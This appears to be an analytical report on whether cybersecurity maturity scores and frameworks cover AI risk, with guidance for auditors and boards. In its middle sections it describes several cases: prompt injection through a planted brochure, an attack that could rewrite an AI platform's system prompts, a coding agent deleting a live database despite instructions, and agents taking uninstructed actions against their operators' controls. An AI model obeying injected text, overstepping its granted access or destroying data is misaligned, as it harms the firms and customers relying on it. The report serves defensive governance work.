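# Does mature cybersecurity governance prepare a firm for AI risk, or give it false confidence?

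## The two arguments, and what a cybersecurity maturity score measures

Cybersecurity governance consists of the policies, roles, reporting lines and checks a firm uses to direct and oversee the protection of its systems and data. For example, a board might ask the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs the security programme, to report every quarter on how many servers lack critical updates. AI governance consists of the policies, roles and checks a firm uses to decide which AI it uses, for what purposes and within what limits, and who is accountable for the results. For example, a retailer might let a chatbot answer questions about deliveries but not promise refunds, and make the head of customer service accountable for what the chatbot tells customers.

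Most large firms had cybersecurity governance long before they needed AI governance, and they may be tempted to extend it to AI. The foundation argument is that firms can build AI governance on mature cybersecurity governance. The false-confidence argument is that treating AI as an information security issue leads firms to believe they are protected against AI failures when they are not.

Information security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. In a hospital, this means that only the people treating a patient can read the record, nobody can alter a dosage unnoticed, and nurses can open the record whenever they need it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, such as an assistant that reads an employee's email, finds a free hour and sends a meeting invitation. An agent may do harm before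 anyone checks its work, for example by sending a mistaken email, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone believes it.

### How firms rate maturity

A maturity score rates how well established and consistently applied a firm's security practices are. A firm that reviews its staff's access rights every quarter, following a written procedure and recording each review, will score well on access. It would score just as well if no review had ever found a problem, because the score doesn't measure how much harm the practices prevent.

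The scores and badges that boards see are usually based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that writes standards but does not regulate. Version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2024) groups the outcomes of good security under six functions. Govern covers strategy, roles, policy and oversight. Identify covers knowing the firm's assets, suppliers and risks, and Protect covers safeguards such as access control and staff training. Detect means finding attacks and compromises, Respond means acting on them, and Recover means restoring whatever they damaged. Each function breaks down into categories and then into specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of the firm's software. Firms choose how to achieve these outcomes.

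Alongside the functions, NIST defines four tiers, Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive, which range from ad hoc responses to practices that keep improving. At a Tier 2 (Risk Informed) firm, for example, people know about cybersecurity risks, but the firm has no organisation-wide way of managing them. Staff share security information informally, and the firm knows that its suppliers carry risks but doesn't act on them consistently.

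NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, last updated in 2016, states that the framework's tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels", although they look like them. The tiers are meant to help a firm decide whether it has integrated cybersecurity into its wider risk management well enough for its mission, legal duties and appetite for risk. NIST wrote that guidance for the first version of the framework. The entry on tiers in NIST's current *Frequently Asked Questions* omits the statement about maturity levels but does not withdraw it. NIST still encourages firms to move to a higher tier when risks or mandates are greater, or when the benefit justifies the cost, so a firm that stays at Tier 2 on purpose may be using the framework as NIST intended.

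The firm's own leadership generally picks the tier. In its quick-start guide to the tiers, NIST (2024) lets a firm reuse the published descriptions, rewrite them or use its own, and recommends choosing a tier for the whole firm, a function or a category rather than for each specific outcome. Two firms at Tier 3 may therefore have measured themselves against different descriptions, and a firm's tier would not show whether it has, for example, listed its AI software. NIST does not check the tier a firm picks or certify anyone, has no plans for a conformity assessment programme, and recommends no particular model for measuring the framework's effectiveness.

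So the number a board sees often comes from a scale that someone other than NIST has added to the framework. Auditing firms tend to use Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which began in software engineering. According to Packt's *Tiers*, a chapter in a practitioners' book on the framework, this changes the original intention, which was to evaluate and reduce risks. The Secure Controls Framework, whose publisher offers its own maturity scale, gives a rough conversion to that scale in which Tier 1 equals level 1 and so on up to Tier 4. The scale runs from 0 to 5, so a firm in NIST's top tier scores 4.

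ISO/IEC 27001 has no levels at all; a firm passes or it doesn't. It is the international standard for an information security management system, meaning the routine by which a firm assesses its security risks, chooses controls, checks them and corrects what fails. An outside certification body audits the routine, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and comes back each year for a shorter audit. The firm must compare its controls with a reference list, 93 of them in the 2022 edition, and justify any that it leaves out. What the certificate attests is that the firm runs a working process for managing security risk. It is no guarantee that a particular system is secure, and if the firm's risk assessment overlooks an AI system, that system can go without suitable controls while the certificate stands. (A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with management systems for AI.)

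A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, based on criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Providers such as cloud and software companies commission the reports to show to customers. Every report covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months. It lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found, which are worth reading along with the opinion. The provider's own management writes the description of the system being examined. That description may leave out the provider's suppliers, possibly including the company whose AI model the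 product runs on.

The firm chooses what each assessment covers. A NIST profile, the document in which a firm records its current and target outcomes, can cover the whole organisation or only its financial systems. An ISO certificate can cover one data centre, and a SOC 2 report one product. A director who sees a good result should ask whether the assessment covered the firm's AI. For example, a certificate for the payments platform may be accurate, but it doesn't cover an AI agent that the sales team has connected to a customer database elsewhere.

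### The case for building on security, and the case against relying on it

AI systems are software that runs on servers, holds data, comes from suppliers and works through accounts. A firm that cannot tell who has access to its customer database also cannot tell what an AI agent with an employee's account might reach. NIST lists outcomes already in its cybersecurity framework that apply to AI: monitoring the risks of third-party AI tools, keeping software inventories that include AI, patching the technology that AI runs on, and training staff to use AI tools with security in mind. The agency has no immediate plans to change the framework's core for AI. Some existing controls apply to AI unchanged. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives the example of encrypting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

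On this view, the habits of governance also carry over to AI. A firm with a mature programme already has an executive who is accountable for risk, a register of risks and a board used to asking about them. Witte (2026) writes in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, that "cybersecurity governance should be central to all risk management activities". The draft covers risk from information and communications technology, and NIST counts AI among such risks, so the statement applies to AI too.

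The ratings agency S&P Global put it more bluntly in a report of 26 May 2026, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive: "AI has not changed what effective cybersecurity looks like." Its analysts thought AI had changed the speed and scale at which weaknesses come to light. They were responding to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds software vulnerabilities. A second trade report, Auto Remarketing's *S&P Global Ratings ponders if Anthropic’s Mythos is ‘inflection point’ or ‘evolution’*, adds S&P's point that a firm's success in using AI for defence while managing the threats AI poses depends on the quality of its governance, its leaders' decisions and its investment priorities, all of which a credit analyst can observe.

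S&P was writing about attackers who use AI, so the sentence doesn't show that good security covers the risks from a bank's own AI, such as a chatbot that misleads customers. The analysts treated AI governance as something further to look for, and from a credit perspective they wanted to know whether it had operational authority or only an advisory role.

The false-confidence argument begins with failures that leave confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer about a refund policy that does not exist. Nobody stole data or altered a record, and the service stayed up. The security controls all worked, but the firm may still owe the refund. Other failures involve an attacker who needs no stolen password. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. An AI agent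 can also do damage using only the access the firm meant it to have.

The closest thing to an official statement of this case is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new term for AI. A White House order of 29 September 2026 imposed it on federal agencies but left legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*) The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, so a control incident has no attacker. The agencies write that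 such incidents "introduce novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that they may also suit firms that deploy such agents.

That supports the premise about AI failures, but not the claim about confidence, that a director who sees a high score stops asking about AI. NIST, NSA and CISA do not make that claim, and they explicitly build their practices on the Cybersecurity Framework. Some commenters on NIST's draft guidance for AI came closer. They objected to the recurring phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", and NIST acknowledges the complaint that it may obscure where AI changes the risk. The commenters named prompt attacks, theft of model weights and risks in training data as exceeding standard controls. If a stock phrase can lead security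 professionals to miss the difference, a single number on a board slide could presumably lead directors to miss it too. That inference is plausible but needs its own evidence.

### Three claims inside the foundation argument

The two sides are closer than they sound. A base can be real while the building on top is missing, and neither S&P nor NIST holds that mature security takes care of AI as a whole. The quarrel is over how much a reader may conclude from the score, and here the foundation argument tends to run three claims together:

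1. Necessity: a firm cannot govern its AI well without mature security.
2. Sufficiency: a firm with mature security needs nothing more to govern its AI.
3. Prediction: firms with more mature security have fewer AI incidents.

A firm with careless security and well-governed AI would be evidence against the claim that mature cybersecurity is necessary for governing AI well, though such a firm may not exist. The claim that it is sufficient is much easier to refute, because a single AI failure that happens while every security control works as designed would be enough. The chatbot that invented a refund policy may be such a case.

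The prediction claim is statistical, so no single case can settle it. Testing it requires incident counts from many firms, with allowance for the likelihood that mature firms are larger, use more AI and notice more of their incidents. The prediction claim could also be true while the sufficiency claim is false. Well-run firms may manage both security and AI well, in which case a high score would go with fewer AI incidents even if the security controls had prevented none of them. A regulator could reasonably use such a score to decide which firms to inspect first, but it would not justify a director's decision to leave AI out of the audit plan.

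### What NIST's draft profile for AI covers

NIST's most direct attempt to join security to AI is the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published in December 2025. They go through the framework outcome by outcome and add considerations under three headings: securing the organisation's AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They assume that organisations "already have a cybersecurity program in place" and exclude considerations beyond cybersecurity.

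The assumption is close to the necessity claim, but Megas and colleagues do not test it. They give less support to the sufficiency claim, even within security. They write that AI's behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems, and that some vulnerabilities are difficult to mitigate because they are inherent in the model or its training data. The profile's limited scope matters more to a board. Its introduction mentions that AI can make mistakes and give confident wrong answers, yet a firm that achieved every outcome in the profile would have dealt with such answers only where they affect security. NIST has a separate AI Risk Management Framework for the rest, and its cybersecurity framework notes that AI has cybersecurity and privacy risks "as well as many other types of risk".

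The profile, which NIST's site now calls the "Cyber SI Profile" after the September order on terminology, is not final. NIST received more than 1,400 comments before the comment period closed on 30 January 2026. It had planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Two of the changes that NIST put up for discussion in April affect how a firm should read the next version. One option was to rate how far AI-specific considerations depart from traditional ones for each outcome (minimal, significant or substantial), which would have helped firms judge how much of their security programme carries over. NIST preferred to drop ratings altogether. It also proposed replacing "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified",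 and defining the new phrase to mean that the existing programme's activities are sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. It preferred this to an alternative that would have reminded firms to check that safeguards actually reach their AI components, integrations, and output and action channels. If the phrase stays in the final text, an auditor should read "sufficient" narrowly, as a judgement about one security outcome at a time.

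## Listing a firm's AI systems and sorting the ways they can fail

An assessment of a firm starts with a list of its AI systems, because nobody can check whether a security control covers an unrecorded system. AI enters a firm in four ways. The firm buys some systems, such as a chatbot for its website, and builds others, such as a model that predicts which customers will leave. Suppliers add AI to software the firm already uses, so an accounting package may gain an invoice-reading assistant without a new contract. Staff also bring in tools that nobody approved.

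Purchasing records will show most of the AI systems a firm bought, and cloud bills and code repositories will show most of those it built. To find AI inside other software, someone has to ask the suppliers or read their release notes. Unapproved tools are the hardest to find. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) describe employees who work through personal ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude accounts, outside the firm's sign-in system and network monitoring. A web gateway can flag visits to AI sites from an office laptop, but not from an employee's own phone. Bello and Hastings add that banning such tools without offering a usable alternative tends to make employees hide experiments they had been running openly. If a firm bans personal accounts and then finds none, employees may still be using them in secret, and an anonymous survey would probably reveal more.

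### What to record about each system

The inventory should list what each system can read, what it can do and who relies on it. For an invoice assistant, the firm might record that the assistant reads supplier emails and the ledger, can draft payments but not release them, and serves two clerks. Anyone who can email the firm can therefore get text into the model's input, but a clerk still has to release any payment. If the firm later lets the assistant release payments under £500, it has to update the entry, even though the software is the same.

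In *The Infinite Surface*, an article for the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), Yee-Sobraques (2026) writes that "the operative question is what each tool can reach". She counts both the systems a tool connects to and the decisions it influences as part of its reach.

A firm should check an AI system's actual credentials to learn what it can change, rather than rely on its owner's description. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. If asked what the agent could change, the project's owner might naturally but wrongly have answered "the test data".

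People can depend on an AI system without using it. A hiring tool's mistakes, for example, affect the job applicants it scores. It also helps to record what each system is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars to describe the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather. Similarly, a firm can't assume that a model that summarises sales meetings well will do the same with medical notes.

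### Two questions to ask of each failure

After listing the firm's AI systems, the assessor writes down the ways each one could do harm. For each potential harm, the assessor asks whether it involves an attacker and whether the firm's security controls would prevent it if they all worked as designed. Both questions are necessary because some attacks succeed even when every control works, and some security controls prevent accidents.

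"As designed" means as this firm designed its controls, not as an ideal firm would have. The table sorts eight failures.

| Failure | Attacker? | Would working security controls have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a known flaw in an unpatched server to copy the customer file behind a support chatbot | Yes | Yes. Timely patching would have closed the hole |
| An employee pastes a client list into a personal chatbot account | No | Yes on an office laptop with data-loss controls, no on a private phone |
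| A supplier hides instructions in a brochure, and the purchasing assistant then recommends that supplier | Yes | Usually not. The brochure came by an approved route, and the assistant had permission to read it |
| A chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund terms | No | No |
| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | No | No |
| A coding agent deletes live customer records while testing a fix | No | Only if the design keeps the agent away from live data |
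| A manager dismisses staff on an automated score that nobody reviewed | No | No |
| Fraudsters fake a finance chief on a video call, and an employee wires them money | Yes | No. The employee had authority to pay |

The poisoned brochure is a case of prompt injection. It belongs with the security team because there is an attacker to keep out, but a high score for access control is weak evidence that the firm would have stopped it.

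How to classify the deleted records depends on the firm. Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the Replit incident offline as a software project whose tests ran on the live database, along with a matched copy whose tests ran on a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions with the first version, while no records were lost in the 15 sessions with the second. A firm that keeps test and live data apart can therefore answer "yes" to the question about controls, but one whose agent holds live credentials has to answer "no", since none of its controls failed.

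That second firm can still fix the problem with a security measure, by removing the credentials. Changing access rights would not correct the refund terms or the hiring tool, which need someone who knows the refund policy or employment law. It therefore helps to note beside each "no" whether a better security design would have made it a "yes".

The faked video call is based on a case that Yee-Sobraques describes, in which an employee of a Hong Kong multinational wired $25 million to fraudsters in January 2024. The criminals did not breach a network or steal a password. They used their own AI, which would never have appeared in the firm's inventory, so the remedy is payment procedures such as calling back on a known number.

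One system can also fail in more than one way. An analyst with a personal chatbot account can leak a client list by pasting it into the chatbot, and can also copy a sales figure that the chatbot invented. Bello and Hastings point out that technical controls prevent data from leaving the firm but do nothing about fabricated output.

### Safety, security, hazards and threats

The question about an attacker depends on a distinction between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

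A message from Alice to Bob shows the difference between guarding against accidents and guarding against attacks. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether the two match. This catches accidental changes but not deliberate ones, because an attacker can alter the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To detect tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the attacker lacks. Protection against attackers can also miss accidental failures. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, even a perfect authentication code would only confirm that the answer reached the customer unaltered.

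Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because it is biased. They also stress that security failures and safety failures can cause each other. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that accepts its input too readily is easier to manipulate.

If failures are divided by intent, pasting the client list into a chatbot would count as a safety failure because it was an accident, yet the security team owns the tools that might have caught it. The sorting test therefore includes a separate question about controls.

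Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an attacker, from harming the system. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The term "threat" is narrower and covers only undesirable events that can affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The hiring tool's tendency to mark down older applicants is a hazard. Estimating how many applicants it will reject unfairly, and how badly that will harm them, gives the risk. The tendency isn't a threat, because the data stay private, unaltered and available.

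Khlaaf objects that AI developers borrow security methods to support claims about safety. Threat-scoring schemes rate how serious a vulnerability is, not how much harm a working system might do to the people around it. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether the organisation can detect it and respond, but AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. A director who reads that the firm's chatbot "passed red teaming" could easily conclude that the firm had practised catching an intruder, when testers had only asked the chatbot provocative questions. Khlaaf warns that such borrowed terms can create "a false sense of assurance and safety".

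She also treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can contain a threat model. This reverses the order in the foundation argument, where AI governance is built on security. But her point is about methods of analysis, and a firm could accept it and still find that its security department is the best place to start.

A third approach is to widen the definition of security. In *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, Aydin (2025), an independent researcher, proposes adding trust and autonomy to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust here means checking the claims a system makes, and autonomy means preserving people's ability to make their own decisions (not the independence of an AI agent). His example is a financial model whose conclusions drift because an attacker feeds it slightly biased information over many exchanges, without breaching any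 access controls.

Aydin draws on 12,180 trials with seven AI architectures. Depending on the model, defences changed vulnerability by anything from a 96% reduction to a 135% increase, which is a good reason for a firm to test a defence on the model it uses. The proposal would give a security team a reason to care about wrong answers, but it focuses on attackers and helps little with errors that nobody provoked, such as a refund error. The scores also need careful reading, because Aydin rescales them so that the lowest of the seven weaknesses he studied is always zero. Identity confusion, in which a model takes on a role that overrides its limits, therefore has an inherent risk of 0, although attacks that exploited it had a median success rate of 21.7%.

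### Are model errors just product defects?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique", and its Appendix B lists how they differ from those of ordinary software. The training data may not represent the setting in which a firm uses the system, or may go out of date, so the system may need more frequent maintenance. Developers find it harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and can struggle even to decide what to test.

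In the appendix, NIST accepts that cybersecurity frameworks can help with the security and privacy of AI. But it says the guidance available at the time could not adequately manage harmful bias or deal comprehensively with security attacks such as model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and membership inference (working out whether a person's data was in the training set). NIST published this in January 2023, long before it drafted its cybersecurity profile for AI. It is now revising the framework that contains the appendix, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so an auditor who relies on the appendix should cite the version.

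Yee-Sobraques takes the opposite view of model errors. She sees invented answers and declining accuracy as product development problems that industry will eventually standardise, as it did with earlier technologies, and considers them operational risks but not systemic ones. She objects to the World Economic Forum ranking AI as a risk category alongside cyber insecurity, because AI works through all the other categories and a separate heading suggests firms can govern it in isolation.

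She has a point about the heading. The wrong refund terms are a matter of consumer law and the hiring tool one of employment law, and a single line for "AI" in the risk register, with a single owner, could hide both. But her five cases provide no evidence either way on her forecast that unprovoked errors will fade, because all five had an attacker. One of them, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, involves no AI as she describes it.

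Other sources give the forecast some support. Wang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 reconstructed incidents. It did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models they had tested before. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify public reports, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. But that share could have fallen without any improvement if other kinds of reports grew faster, and reports about generated images, voices and video have grown to about half of the total.

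Better models would do little to prevent two of the failures in the table. The shared database was part of the project's setup, and no AI supplier can standardise its customers' databases. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, removing the cause blamed in the original report cut harm to at most 1% of sessions for every model. The dismissals involve software that produces a score on request, which has no defect to fix. Khlaaf argues that safety must cover harm from a system that meets its specification, and automatic dismissals may be exactly what a buyer specified. A firm also has to pay this year's refunds, whatever the industry eventually standardises.

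### How many recorded incidents involved an attack

The largest studies draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms that held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 874 incidents in the database in January 2025. Two of the researchers independently labelled each incident with every category that applied, then settled their disagreements. An unreliable model figured in 50.3% of incidents, harmful or biased output in 32.4%, irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9%, and malicious use in 27.7%. Only 2.1% involved a model leaking data, and 3.1% a failure in managing data. Gao and colleagues caution that the database reflects what users can see, so data failures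 are probably more common than these figures suggest.

Even the 27.7% figure overstates attacks on firms' own AI, since many malicious users use AI against other people, as the fraudsters on the video call did. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse but only 76 under privacy and security, based on an automatic classification.

Two catalogues of AI agent failures differ widely. In one, Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent did real-world harm. There was no attacker in 62, and only 2 were prompt injections. Data was lost in 32 and disclosed in 10. Language models labelled the incidents. Another model labelled them again without seeing the original labels, and agreed in 66 of the 72 cases on whether there was an attacker.

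*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, and a second person reviewed every one. The closest match to the other catalogue is the 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of these, 44 came from attacks and 34 from failures with no adversary.

Attackers therefore account for 14% of the harmful incidents in one catalogue and 54% in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from which incidents the researchers included. Wang and colleagues exclude harm caused by an agent's malicious owner and count ten attack campaigns separately. Adding those campaigns would raise their share from 14% to about 24%. Kumar and colleagues include both misuse and campaigns. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, though they also criticise security tests for overlooking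 failures that involve no attacker.

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. Some of the growth comes from AI developers' own evaluations, and wider use of agents would raise both counts even if agents had not become more dangerous.

All these numbers depend on who reports the incidents. Wang and colleagues also collected 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and 88 involved an adversary, as expected from people who look for security holes. A security chief who follows that research will hear almost entirely about attackers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases hold only what someone published or volunteered, without activity logs or details of the system. The owner of a deleted database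 has good reason to complain in public, but the victim of a hidden instruction may never learn of it. Wrong answers can go unnoticed too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

None of these shares gives the odds for a particular firm, because nobody knows how many AI systems ran without incident. The firm's own failures over the past year are a better guide, and the assessor can ask the two questions about each one. The security team's incident log will not be enough, because failures that set off no alert may be missing from it. Those are more likely to show up in customer complaints, corrected answers, decisions reversed on appeal and restored backups.

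## Checking what data security and access management do for AI

An AI system can open a file only through an account that has access to it, so a firm's existing access rules also limit what its AI can leak. This is the strongest part of the foundation argument, and an assessor can test it by checking what each account can open.

### Whose permissions an assistant uses

An AI assistant connected to company files generally uses either the permissions of the person asking or those of a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

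Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, shows users only data that they already have permission to view, according to Microsoft. But staff often have permission to view far more than they know about. Suppose someone in human resources once put a salary spreadsheet on a shared site and, to save typing in names, opened the site to "Everyone except external users". Any employee could have read the spreadsheet, but the salaries stayed private because nobody outside the department knew the file existed. After the firm switches on Copilot, an employee asks what senior analysts earn, and Copilot finds the spreadsheet and answers, even though nobody's permissions have changed.

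Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a similar example and calls over-sharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. An attacker who takes over an employee's account also benefits, because the assistant will search everything that employee can open. *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, from the trade site Petri, states the foundation argument most plainly: "The mistake is treating this as an AI governance project." That is right about over-sharing, because the remedy is to correct the permissions, which would have been worth doing without any AI.

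A good score for access management is only partly reassuring. In a quarterly review, a firm may confirm that every member of the human resources group belongs there but miss that the salary site is open to everyone by another route. An assessor can ask for a more direct check. *New report on Everyone except external users*, a Microsoft announcement from August 2026, describes a report that lists the individual items a firm has opened to its "everyone" groups. The date of the last check also matters, because new files and sharing links keep accumulating. A simpler test is to sign in as a junior employee and ask the AI assistant about salaries, redundancies and board papers.

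An assistant that uses a service account can read whatever the account can read, regardless of who is using the assistant. If a human resources chatbot's account can open the department's whole drive, an employee who isn't allowed to open the disciplinary files may still get a summary of them, unless the chatbot separately checks who is asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that firms that treat agents as service accounts give them the worst properties of those accounts, which are long-lived credentials stored in configuration files and standing permissions that nobody reviews.

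### Narrowing what an assistant can reach

Four familiar security controls reduce this exposure, and each has a weakness worth testing.

Classification means labelling data by sensitivity so that software can apply rules to it. In Microsoft's system, a label can encrypt a document and give a reader the right to view it without the right to extract its contents. Microsoft says Copilot needs both rights to return the data, so an employee may be able to read a merger plan that Copilot cannot summarise. A firm can also configure Copilot to exclude everything labelled "Confidential".

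Labels don't protect unlabelled files, and the software that enforces them can fail. On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was processing confidential emails despite a rule against it. Office365ITPros, in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), traces this to a Microsoft coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was still rolling out on 10 February. The harm was probably limited, because those folders mostly hold a user's own messages. But an auditor who inspected the rule during those weeks would have found it correctly configured. A better check is to put a labelled message about an invented project in several folders, then ask the assistant about the project.

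Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the invoice assistant can open the accounts mailbox but not the finance chief's, even when the finance chief asks it to. This limits the damage from both kinds of inherited access.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because an agent chooses its actions as it runs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Removing the more powerful tool is therefore more reliable than instructing an agent to prefer the weaker one.

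Short-lived credentials are keys that expire, sometimes within minutes, so one copied from a log file on Monday is useless on Tuesday. Expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a key while it is valid, and a working agent gets a new key when the old one expires. A firm can go further and keep keys away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate custodian that holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission for the request, and carries out the operation itself, so the agent has no key to reveal. An assessor should ask for the expiry dates of the keys that agents use, including any that suppliers hold.

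The remaining control is to give each agent its own identity. If an assistant works under the name of Priya, a clerk, the log will show Priya deleting a record whether she did it or the assistant did. The firm also can't shut out the assistant without shutting out Priya. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore requires that agents not impersonate users. With separate identities, the firm can restrict the assistant to actions that both it and Priya are allowed to take, and withdraw its access without affecting hers.

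*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a useful identity record contains: the particular agent, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions. An assessor could choose one agent and ask the firm to fill in those fields. If the security team needs a week to find out who authorised the agent, the firm's identity management does not cover its AI, however well it scores for managing staff accounts.

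Little of this is new to a security department. NIST describes many of the difficulties with agent identity as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) hopes to publish a practical guide to agent identity, but the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". For now, an assessor can use existing identity standards but has no finished NIST guide to applying them to agents.

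### An old weakness in McKinsey's AI platform

On 28 February 2026 the security company CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, and that 22 of them did not require a login.

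One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. It handled the search terms safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command. The agent could therefore put commands in a field name, and the database would run them. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest weaknesses in web software. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages.

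The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, for example to make Lilli include confidential details in answers that consultants would then paste into client documents. CodeWall does not claim to have changed anything.

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, did not publish the exact commands it used. D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI, concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record supports the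 claim that this type of weakness existed but does not prove every reported number.

The case is good evidence for the necessity claim. Nobody had to trick the model, and a policy on what Lilli may tell consultants would have offered little protection while a stranger could rewrite its instructions. The case is weaker evidence about maturity scores, since McKinsey's statement includes none. CodeWall says McKinsey's scanners had found nothing in the two years Lilli had been running, so assessors should not stop at a clean scan. At other firms, they can also ask which accounts can change an AI system's prompts and whether each change is logged. D'Angelo recommends managing prompts as controlled configuration, as a firm manages its code.

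### Reading IBM's breach figures

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study is the usual source for the claim that poor access control causes AI breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five had a breach involving an attack on AI models or applications, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a careful reading of the study, gives the one-in-five figure as 21%. It adds that 35% of all the organisations had no AI governance policy and another 33% were still writing one.

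IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gave similar figures. Of 600 breached organisations, 13% had an AI-related breach, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Of all 600, 63% had no finished AI policy.

To judge whether access controls would have prevented these breaches, a director who sees the 97% also needs to know how many of the firms without a breach lacked those controls. If the share was about the same, the 97% is not evidence that the controls prevent breaches.

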